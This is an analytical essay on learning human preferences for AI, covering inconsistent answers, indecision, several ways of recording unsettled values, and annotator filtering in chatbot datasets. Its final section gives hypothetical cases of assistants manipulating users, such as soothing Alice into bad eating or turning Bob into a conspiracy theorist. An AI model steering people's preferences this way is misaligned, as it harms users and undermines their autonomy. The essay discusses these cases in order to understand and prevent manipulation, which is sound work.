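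Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, and frequent slips would make the estimates worse. Someone with fixed values who often clicked the wrong button could therefore end up in the last group. This may partly explain the strong correlation (0.65) between the two kinds of steadiness. But random error is a poor explanation for the falling entropy, because it would not lead people to use steadily simpler rules.

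Models predicted the unsteady participants less well. A personal model using the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. For three of the four training sessions, the last group's personal models also made more errors as time passed. This is the study's best evidence that some preferences were changing, because a person who makes mistakes at a constant rate should be just as hard to predict a week later. However, participants might also have become more careless.

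The choices did not show why people's reasoning had changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, in which case a machine should probably learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers would be better to learn from. Participants who kept using many facts may not have formed a preference, or they may have thought that a decision about someone's life deserved a complicated answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

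The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* reports how much some participants said each fact had influenced them. People with steady answers rated more facts as important than their choices reflected, and this gap was larger for them than for people with unsteady answers. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in their own words. Still, it is a reason not to treat consistency as proof that someone is choosing by the standards she would endorse.

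### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also contradict themselves in a predictable direction. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described what happens when people compare a bet that will almost certainly pay a little with a long shot that could pay a lot. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If the price is the amount of money that someone values as much as the bet, then

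- U(safer bet) > U(long shot), according to her choice;
- U(long shot) > U(safer bet), according to her prices.

When people's choice between two bets contradicts the prices they put on them, most have chosen the bet that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Random mistakes should produce roughly as many contradictions in the other direction. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the way a researcher asks the question helps determine the result.

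This is evidence against a single utility function that every method of questioning would reveal. People still seem to care about both money and risk, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, much as Nadia has no fixed rate for trading salary against living near her parents.

There is a similar gap between methods when people judge chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the four. People's ratings and rankings in the same trial agreed on the favourite 68.8 per cent of the time, against about 25 per cent by chance. Some of the disagreement could be ordinary error, since the study did not test whether ratings and rankings differed in a consistent direction.

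The same people were much more consistent about their general principles. Two years earlier, they had each written a short statement of how an AI should behave. When they read it again, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47 per cent edited it. Agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same thing again, so the 92 per cent probably overstates their consistency. Still, people can have settled principles without knowing how they apply to a particular case.

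### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from inconsistent answers that much of the data used to train chatbots may not contain preferences at all. They divide people's responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type of response | What produced it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
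| Constructed preference | The person formed a judgement on the spot | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen participants |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real attitude, perhaps not yet a settled one | Use it for training |

Several tests of consistency have been proposed. Repeating a question later should expose non-attitudes, while rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Changing the order of the options should reveal people who put in little effort. Researchers can also check whether someone answers different questions about the same value coherently. None of these tests would detect two people who each use the word "helpful" consistently but mean different things by it.

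Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts because she weighs legitimate considerations differently each time, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to doing the same when her choices are guesses or reactions to surface wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues took one of their two datasets from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people used a slider to score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They looked for similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs among 683. The two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and only 44 of those 65 pairs also came from the same model. These 44 are the best evidence of inconsistency, because a person can give different scores to different replies without contradicting herself.

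In one case, someone rated the same friendly reply to their "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

They made these classifications by reading the exchanges. If they could not think of a plausible preference that anyone might have about an exchange, they usually called the inconsistency a non-attitude, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges predictably ended up in that category. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one could produce the same ratings. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political questions, and they classified none of those four as non-attitudes. The cases therefore suggest that people lack firm opinions about greetings, but provide little evidence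 that they lack opinions about values.

The way PRISM collected ratings suggests another explanation. After someone's opening message, up to four models replied, and the person rated the replies side by side. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies to each later message. People were therefore rating each reply partly against the others on the screen and partly to choose which model to talk to. Someone could reasonably give the same greeting 100 when the other replies were clumsy and 50 when one of them was better. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but the other replies could still differ. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a numerical scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

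### Different wording for the same request

The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests. They found seven and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time.

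One of these pairs contained two versions of a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But the average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so participants may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers considered unimportant.

A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing. The average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 per cent of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. The wording seems to have moved different people in opposite directions. This could be evidence of constructed preferences, if one person noticed the mention of a security researcher and another the request for detailed steps. Some of the differences could also come from careless answers, which are hard to rule out because nobody rated exactly the same text twice.

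### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests, and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. These results use a different measure of inconsistency:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (average variance of random sets of her ratings).

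A theme is a subject such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The ratio can make steady ratings look inconsistent because it compares ratings of *different* requests. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful person should often rate two requests on the same subject differently. Suppose Nadia rates five requests about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same ratings next month. If she spreads her ratings for other subjects just as widely, her ratio is about 1. Her brother thinks the whole subject of self-harm is dangerous and rates all five requests between 85 and 95, but uses the full scale for other subjects. His ratio is close to 0, which makes him look much more consistent than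 Nadia.

The headline figure of 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of people with below-median and above-median ratios. If the two halves are equal in size, removing the above-median half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five people, using only people with low ratios changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only people with high ratios changed it on 11. Seventeen changes are 11 per cent of the 150 requests, not the reported 18.6 per cent. The reported figure would make sense if it combined both sets of changes, which total 28, or if the simulation covered only about 91 requests.

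The choice of annotators affects the verdict, but this doesn't show that the excluded people had no preferences. People with high ratios gave lower harm ratings on average, so excluding them makes the dataset stricter. Some of them may be more permissive or draw finer distinctions. If so, the filter discards their values as noise, which is the kind of mistake that critics of value learning want to avoid.

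Li and colleagues interpret disagreement between people differently. They found that harm ratings varied systematically with people's backgrounds. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These effects were small compared with the differences between requests, but they are a reason to check whether an unusual annotator has unusual values before excluding her. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

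### Changing an answer on purpose

In all these studies, researchers had to guess whether people knew they were contradicting themselves. In an experiment published in 2017, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva removed much of this doubt by telling people in advance that they would choose between the same two gambles several times in a row. A large majority still gave different answers at least once, mostly when neither gamble was clearly better. Forgetfulness and changes of mood are unlikely explanations, because the questions came one right after another.

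Many participants said they had varied their answers deliberately. Some were also willing to pay a small amount for a coin toss to decide between two gambles. An ordinary utility function cannot explain this. If the toss costs c in units of utility, its value is

½U(A) + ½U(B) − c,

which is always less than the value of the better option. Even someone who was exactly indifferent should pick either gamble for free.

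People might mix their answers because they are unsure which gamble is better and want to hedge, or because they would regret choosing the wrong one themselves. If Nadia answered A, then B, then A for either reason, an analyst who treated the B as an error would misunderstand her. But deliberate mixing doesn't prove that she lacks a preference. Some economists describe people who have complete preferences over gambles and like a mixture more than either option alone. The experiment is evidence against slips as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether people mix their answers because they have no preference or because they prefer the mixture.

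### What response times can add

The time someone takes to answer can provide information that the answer lacks. In 2021 the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that an analyst can sometimes use response times to infer which option a person prefers on average, even without knowing the shape of the noise in that person's choices.

Write w for the difference in utility between A and B that Nadia feels on a particular occasion. She answers A if w is positive and B if it is negative, and she answers faster the further w is from zero. The average of w is

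E[w] = ∫ P(w > d) dd − ∫ P(w < −d) dd, with both integrals running from 0 to infinity.

Each distance d corresponds to a time limit. P(w > d) is the probability that she answers A within that limit, and P(w < −d) is the probability that she answers B within it. So if she gives at least as many A answers as B answers within every time limit, the average cannot favour B.

Counting answers alone can be misleading about which option a person values more on average. Suppose someone chooses A 60 times out of 100, always slowly, and B 40 times, always quickly. If a slow A means she values A more by 0.1, and a quick B means she values B more by 2, the average value of A minus B is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.74, so she values B more on average.

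This improves on the usual noise models, but it assumes that a difference in utility lies behind every answer. A person with no opinion who clicks quickly to finish the survey would look like someone with strong feelings that keep reversing. In the kidney study, slower answers were less stable overall; stability was about 8 percentage points lower at a participant's slowest response time than at her fastest. But among people with unsteady answers, those whose models shifted answered faster than those whose models stayed the same. Because unstable answers can be slow or fast, response times are better evidence of how strong a preference is than of whether it exists.

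### How deliberation changes valuations

People's valuations can also change while they are choosing. After picking one of two similar options, people tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists long explained this as an attempt to feel better about the decision. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested whether the change starts before the decision.

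In one study, 178 people rated 100 snacks, chose between 50 pairs and then rated all the snacks again. Each pair contained two snacks that people in an earlier study had rated about equally. Some participants also rated both snacks in a pair while they were choosing between them, and these ratings had already moved apart before they reported a choice. The larger this change, the faster, more confident and more consistent their choices were. In the final ratings, the gap was smaller but still wider than it had been at the start.

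Part of this pattern could arise without any change in preference. Suppose Carol's true ratings of two snacks are 65 and 55, but she carelessly rates both 60. She then chooses the one she likes more, and the next time she rates them accurately. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 10, although her preferences stayed the same. Lee and Holyoak checked for this effect and concluded that it could not explain their results.

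The experiment is evidence that deliberation can change preferences as well as reveal them, at least for snacks. One explanation is that people start with imprecise valuations and refine them when they face a close choice. On that view, Carol's later ratings would be better evidence of what she likes. But people may also temporarily exaggerate small differences to make choosing easier, which would explain why some of the gap disappears afterwards. A utility function fitted to her ratings at the moment of choice would treat that temporary difference as permanent.

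## How indecision and unfinished deliberation could be kept in the record

A single number per option cannot record that Nadia has no ranking of her two jobs, or that Carol was still making up her mind. Christiano proposed storing a whole person who could go on deliberating. An archivist who can't do that could still store more than one number for each option, in any of several ways.

### Letting people answer "undecided"

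The simplest change is to let people decline to choose and to record that answer. Analysts who do this usually assume that people decline when the options are about equally good. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Indecision Modeling* with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Sixty participants had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

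The people who could choose the coin gave 581 answers for the more popular patients, 74 for the less popular ones and 275 for the coin. If each coin answer counts as half a vote for each patient, the more popular patients get 77 per cent of the vote. Among people who had to pick, the more popular patients got 83 per cent, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people in the second group who would have chosen the coin must have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patients.

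So being "undecided" did not mean valuing the options equally. This also gives defenders of value learning some support, since many people who decline to choose apparently lean one way. But some participants may have had a settled view that chance *should* decide, perhaps because they did not want to determine someone's fate themselves.

In a larger experiment, 132 people each made 40 such comparisons with the coin available. McElfresh and colleagues assumed that each person has an underlying utility function but may decline to choose for one of five reasons. For each reason, they gave "undecided" its own score, which enters the Boltzmann choice rule alongside the scores of the two patients. The table leaves out 26 people who never chose the coin.

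| Explanation of a person's answers | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Declines when the options are close in utility | 29 |
| Declines when both options are good | 22 |
| Declines when the options are far apart in utility | 11 |
| Declines when both options are bad | 8 |
| Declines unless one option is better in every respect | 0 |
| Standard Boltzmann model | 5 |
| Random answers | 1 |
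| Neural network, which gives no reason | 30 |

No single explanation of indecision fits everyone, and the gain in prediction was small. For the median participant, the standard model gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 41 per cent, compared with 43 or 44 per cent for the best two indecision models and 33 per cent for guessing. The weights people put on age, drinking and dependants were much the same whichever reason for indecision the model assumed, so an analyst may be able to learn what someone cares about without knowing why she hesitates.

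McElfresh and colleagues also found that two of the indecision models beat the standard one for people who had to pick every time. This could mean that forced choices still reveal some indecision, which would be an important result. But the two models may fit better simply because they allow for more decisive people, since the researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1 and these models double the effect of any gap in utility.

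The explanation that seems to suit Nadia was not the best fit for anyone. Suppose job A beats job B by 10 on salary and loses by 10 on closeness to her parents. This model scores each option by its *worst* advantage over the other, so both jobs score −10. If "undecided" scores −5, she gives that answer 98.7 per cent of the time. If A+ is job A with a bonus worth 5, she takes A+ over A 98.7 per cent of the time but remains undecided between A+ and B 99.3 per cent of the time, which is the pattern no single utility function could produce. But the model would also keep her undecided if firm A offered her another million dollars, because A would still be further from her parents, and this may be part of why it did so badly.

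Recording "undecided" takes little effort and is clearly better than discarding it, as Christiano and colleagues did when contractors could not compare two clips. But Ines, who is indifferent, might choose the coin as readily as Nadia. And a single "undecided" doesn't show whether the person is about to make up her mind or has given up trying.

### Several utility functions at once

A second approach is to store a set of utility functions and treat the person as preferring one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for anyone who satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility apart from completeness. The theorem covers preferences between lotteries over any finite list of outcomes, and over many infinite ones. In symbols, the person likes lottery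 p at least as much as lottery q if and only if

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set U.

For Nadia, two functions are enough. One describes how she values the jobs when she puts money first, and the other how she values them when she puts her parents first.

| Option | Money first | Parents first |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (job A with $1,000 more) | 11 | 4.5 |
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 10 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so the record contains that preference. They rank A and B in opposite orders, and likewise A+ and B, so the record contains no preference within either pair. Adding every weighted average of the two functions would not change this, because any ranking the two functions share also holds in their averages. For Ines, the archivist would store a single function that gives A and B the same number, and the bonus would then make her prefer A+ to B. The set can therefore record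 the difference between her and Nadia.

It also avoids the absurdity about the million dollars. If each extra $1,000 in salary adds 1 to job A's utility on the money-first function and 0.5 on the other, both functions favour A when its salary rises by more than $12,000 and B when A's salary falls by more than $6,000. Nadia is undecided only when the change in A's salary is between those two amounts.

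The set also handles Hare's puzzle about plans X and Y. Both plans give her the same chance of each job, but only X adds a $1,000 bonus. On the money-first function, with B+ worth 5, X averages 8 and Y averages 7. On the parents-first function, with B+ worth 10.5, X averages 7.5 and Y averages 7. X therefore scores higher on both functions, and most people would prefer it too.

*Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) applies a similar rule to uncertainty about what will happen. It assesses each option both optimistically and pessimistically, and ranks one option above another only if both assessments favour it. Nadia might disagree with herself in this way about the commute from job B, even if she knew exactly how much she minded commuting.

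The right set is hard to obtain. Dubra and colleagues show that it is unique in a well-defined sense, but only given all of a person's preferences, including which pairs she does not rank. A record of forced choices doesn't contain that information. The set's boundaries also seem too sharp. Nadia would probably not go from undecided to certain when firm A's offer passed exactly $12,000. Nor does the set record change over time. If the archivist stored Carol's set halfway through her deliberation, a later reader could not tell that it was shrinking towards functions that favour A. A dated series of sets would show this, but the archivist would have to ask her the same questions repeatedly.

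### A spread of utilities for each option

Another possibility is to give each option a range of utilities, with a probability for each. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, developed this method for training chatbots. They start from "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's answer but that the learning system doesn't see. In the simplest version, the system learns an average μ and a spread σ for each option, and predicts choices with

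P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. The spread is not the ordinary uncertainty that comes from having too few answers. It can remain however much data the system collects.

They tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was simply its number. Above 0.8, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The system correctly learned a wide spread of possible utilities for each option above 0.8. A more realistic test used a dataset in which people had judged some chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the system learned from one kind of judgement at a time, the replies themselves accounted for 89 or 77 per cent of the variation in utility, depending on the kind. When it learned from both together without knowing which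 was which, the figure fell to 53 per cent.

So a spread can show that something is missing from the record, but not what is missing. The researchers knew the cause in this case because they had mixed the two kinds of judgement themselves. Their list of hidden contexts includes disagreement between people, mixed objectives, circumstances that the system cannot see, and one person's random errors. A wide spread for job A could have to do with indecision if Nadia values the job differently when she thinks about her parents, but not if the cause is that she shares an account with her brother or sometimes answers carelessly.

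Storing a separate spread for each job also loses information that the set of functions kept. Suppose Nadia puts money first half the time and her parents first the other half. The archivist then records that A is worth 10 or 4, that A+ is worth 11 or 4.5, and that B is worth 4 or 10, each with equal chances. Anyone who draws these values independently will predict that she takes A+ over A only 75 per cent of the time, since a draw of 4.5 for A+ is sometimes paired with a draw of 10 for A. She actually always takes A+, because her mood affects both versions of the job in the same way. Independent draws also predict that she takes A+ over B 75 per cent of the time, when she does so only half the time. To avoid these mistakes, the archivist would have to store which values go together, which means storing whole functions with a probability for each.

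Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest making a machine cautious by having it judge each option by one of the lower values in that option's spread. That makes sense when the low value represents serious harm. In Nadia's case, the machine would compare 4.5 for A+ with 4 for B and accept A+, settling her open question much as an ordinary utility function did. Keeping the spread in the record does not help her if the machine reduces it to one number when it chooses.

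### Someone who is still learning

None of these records describes change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models it directly, with a learner who acts repeatedly and an observer who sees only her actions. One example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres she likes. The paper proves that a learner with "no regret" reveals only her best action. If she takes A every time, she has no regret whether A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 or both are worth the same. No algorithm can tell from her actions which is true.

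An observer can find the best action by assuming that the learner's latest choice is right. This works because a no-regret learner must eventually take the best action almost every time, and copying her one step late adds at most 1 to the total shortfall if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The observer can learn more about someone who follows the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. He counts how often she has taken each action and takes logarithms, much as in the basic fit. Carol's first 100 answers were evenly split, so at that point the method estimates no difference between the jobs. If she then answers A 80 per cent of the time, the estimated difference reaches 1.21 after 1,000 answers in total. It approaches the correct figure of 1.39 as later answers increasingly outnumber the early ones, which stay in the count.

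This is reassuring if Carol is discovering how much she likes each job, because the observer doesn't have to know when she stopped experimenting. He must still know how reliably she chooses, and he may have to wait a long time. But the model fits her situation badly. Its learner takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts, as someone might after watching a bad film. Carol is answering questions about jobs she hasn't started, so she receives no reward to learn from. The guarantees also assume that the true rewards stay fixed. If Carol is creating her preference as she goes, there is nothing for her early estimates to be wrong about, and if Nadia never settles, the model will represent her as having concluded that the jobs are equal.

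### What more thought might be worth

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) instead describes what a person can expect to gain by thinking further about her values. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first each sees only two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it, and finds them equally good. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Sharing the orange" covered several arrangements, one of which suits them both better than anything they had considered.

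The mathematics uses a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Most versions of decision theory keep actions, circumstances and outcomes separate. Jeffrey and Bolker treat all of them as propositions, such as "I take job A", and give each a probability and a utility. Any proposition can be split into more specific ones. "I take job A" might become "I take job A and live in the city" and "I take job A and spend half of each month at my parents' house".

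London and Mohseni call this splitting *refinement*. They assume that a person's present valuation already equals what she expects it to be after more thought. If refinement will give the two versions of A utilities u₁ and u₂, and she gives the first version a probability of q if she takes the job, then

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Once she has told the versions apart, she can choose the better one. The better of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and it is greater unless they are equal. So as long as she is really unsure how the versions will compare, she should expect to gain from refining her favourite option:

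E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A).

Suppose Carol values both jobs at 5. She expects that, after thinking it through, she will value one version of job A at 7 and the other at 3, but she doesn't know which. If she considers each version equally likely to be the one worth 7, the average is 5, which matches her current valuation. After thinking, she can choose the version worth 7, so she expects the thinking to gain her 2.

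An archive could store this expectation alongside her present values. This would improve on the utility function, which assigns 5 to each job and so gives a machine no reason to do anything except pick one. The stored expectation would show that helping her think is worth more to her than either job as she now sees it.

The gain depends on Nadia being able to choose between the versions. If firm A decides where she lives, telling them apart won't let her avoid the one worth 3, although it might lead her to take job B. The theorem also assumes that she has a complete ranking at every stage of her thinking, so it doesn't describe her as she is now.

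London and Mohseni extend the idea to people like Nadia, who have several values they cannot weigh against one another. Nadia may find a version of job A that beats every other option on both salary and closeness to her parents, such as one that lets her work from their town. She could then choose it without ever deciding how much salary a day with them is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped a good assistant would help her find such an option. If none exists, her dilemma is more detailed but still unresolved. The theorem is weaker than it seems, because it shows that refinement has some chance of resolving the dilemma if there was some chance of finding such an option, and those are nearly the same claim. It is still useful because it describes precisely what an assistant should look for.

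The assumption that present valuations equal expected future ones also excludes many real situations. Under it, if Carol expected a year in the city to make her love it, she would already have to value the city more. London and Mohseni accept that their results concern commitments people already have and can make more precise, and set aside experiences that change who they are.

### Working without a fixed target

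Some philosophers and AI researchers do not assume that deliberation leads towards a correct answer. Three of their proposals retain several judgements and describe how to choose an action based on them.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), consider two people who must make a joint decision but have no common scale for comparing their utilities. Each person estimates the ratio of her own stake to the other's, where a stake is the difference between a person's best and worst outcomes. If the estimates disagree, the two take turns moving closer until they match, and whoever has more at stake by the agreed ratio gets her way. That ratio is a convention, and it might have been different if one of them had been more stubborn.

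They designed this for separate people, but the two sides of Nadia's dilemma could bargain in the same way. Suppose that when she thinks about money, the job's salary seems to have twice as much at stake as closeness to her parents, and that when she thinks about her parents, it seems to have half as much. She may settle on a ratio of 1.5 and take A if the parental side makes most of the concessions, or settle on 0.7 and take B if the financial side does. People do sometimes seem to talk themselves into decisions this way. An archive containing only the final ratio would then present an accident of bargaining as one of her values.

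Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), averages over time instead. He combines the beliefs and utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, and the person decides how much weight each self gets. He suggests giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices for what they wanted, and to future selves who share more of the person's present beliefs, hopes and values. This could work well for Carol, who would have to say how much her earlier leaning towards B still counts. Nadia's future selves, however, depend on the choice she is trying to make. Suppose a year in job A would lead her to value A at 10 and B at 4, and a year in job B would do the reverse. With equal weights, both jobs average 7, a tie that a $1,000 bonus would break, so averaging again makes her look indifferent when she isn't. The archive should record each self separately and treat the average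 as one way of reaching a decision.

The AI researcher Abram Demski has a proposal for machines that uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. People first specify several collections of systems that they think would behave acceptably, along with ways of rating them. Systems drawn from these collections then propose new collections and new ratings for one another, and the process repeats until the collections stop changing. No rating is final, including the ratings of what makes a rating good, because anyone can add another round.

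The random choice has a modest benefit here. If A+ and B are both among the best few options, a quantilizer will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, so a thousand people like Nadia would not all end up at whichever firm had offered the last $1,000. But the scheme is still a sketch, and the process could settle on a bad result. It starts from people's first judgements about acceptable behaviour, and if they all thought it acceptable to settle Nadia's question for her, nothing guarantees that a later round would correct this.

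### Waiting is also a choice

A machine that acts only when every stored function agrees may never act. Both of Nadia's job offers lapse on Friday, and if the machine is still waiting for agreement then, she will lose both.

Defenders of the set of functions can answer that doing nothing belongs on the list of options. If Nadia has no other work, both her functions rank each offer above unemployment. The machine then has a clear instruction to accept one of the offers by Friday, but no instruction about which.

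This answer fails when doing nothing is tolerable. Suppose Nadia already has a job worth 6 on both functions. The money-first function ranks A above it and B below it, and the parents-first function does the opposite. Neither offer beats her current job on both, so a machine that makes a change only when both functions favour it will keep her in that job. It would do the same next year with two new offers of the same kind, so a rule that looks neutral favours whatever she already has.

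She could still narrow her options using Isaac Levi's theory of choice, which London and Mohseni summarise. Levi would reject any option that is not best under at least one possible weighting of her two values. With equal weights, A and B are each worth 7 and her present job is worth 6. With any other weights, one of the offers is worth more than 7. Her present job is therefore never the best choice, and Levi would rule it out even though neither offer is better than it on both values. If several options remain, she can choose between them using further values, such as a wish to keep her options open.

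This seems right for most people with Nadia's numbers, but it assumes that some weighting is appropriate. Someone might keep a middling job because she refuses to sacrifice either her career or her parents. London and Mohseni point out that some moral theories forbid certain trade-offs, and a person who held such a theory about her family could reasonably object to Levi's calculation.

London and Mohseni show that if each round of refinement brings the same loss and a smaller expected gain than the one before, a person should keep thinking until the next expected gain would be less than the loss. Suppose Carol expects three more conversations to gain her 2, 1 and 0.5, and the sleep she loses over each is worth 0.6 to her. She should have two of them and then decide, for a net gain of 1.8. A deadline changes the calculation, since she could lose both jobs if she takes one more day to think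 on Friday. If Nadia has good reason to think that further conversations will leave her where she is, their expected gain is close to zero and she may as well sign.

A machine that has to accept a job for someone who is still undecided need not conclude that she preferred that job. It can accept job A and record in the archive that it chose because of a deadline, while her utility functions still ranked the jobs differently. Much of the harm that critics of value learning fear comes from omitting this record, because an arbitrary choice is then used as evidence for the next one.

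### Which changes of mind to respect

A machine that helps people deliberate can also steer them. Nadia's answer may depend on where she starts, so an assistant could decide the outcome by choosing what to show her first, without telling her anything false.

Carroll and colleagues describe how such steering could arise without anyone intending it. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about her diet, so she ends up eating badly and feeling truly content. An assistant rewarded for Nadia's satisfaction a year later would have a similar reason to find out which job would make her easier to satisfy, and to open the conversation in a way that favoured that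 job.

Holding a machine to the person's original preferences doesn't solve this, as Bob's case showed. Carroll and colleagues add that a therapy chatbot built this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would have come to question without it. The same policy would protect Nadia's indecision from any argument that might resolve it. Making the machine plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy, because it removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

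Perhaps a change is legitimate if the person would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best according to every set of preferences that the person could come to have. This is the unanimity rule applied to possible selves instead of functions, and it has the same weakness. In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, which he wants now, but he would then dislike the life and regret having been motivated. An assistant that waited for both selves to agree would therefore leave him alone.

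We cannot identify the legitimate changes from numbers alone. Most people would say that Bob's assistant wronged him by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If it had instead persuaded him to take up swimming, which he dreaded and came to love, his ratings before and after could be exactly the same, but many people would think he was lucky to have it. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own model, in which changing the story can reverse our judgement without changing the mathematics. The difference must lie in how the change came about, which neither a utility function nor a set of them records.

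London and Mohseni's assumption about future valuations suggests one possible test for manipulation, though it would also flag teaching. When Carol reflects honestly, she can't predict which way her valuation will move, since otherwise she would have moved it already. So we might be suspicious when the assistant can predict the direction of a change and she can't. But a doctor who has seen a patient's test results can also predict how the patient's plans will change when he hears them, and telling him isn't manipulation.

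A better sign of trouble may be that the result depends on something the person would consider irrelevant. Nadia would presumably want her decision to depend on the salary and her father's health, not on which of them the assistant mentioned first. An assistant could check for this by going through the considerations again on another day in a different order and showing her both results. This wouldn't catch every kind of influence, since a biased selection of facts can lead to the same conclusion in any order, but it would at least keep the archive from recording the result of one conversation as final. If she reaches A with one order and B with the other, the accurate entry contains both answers, each with the conversation that led to it.
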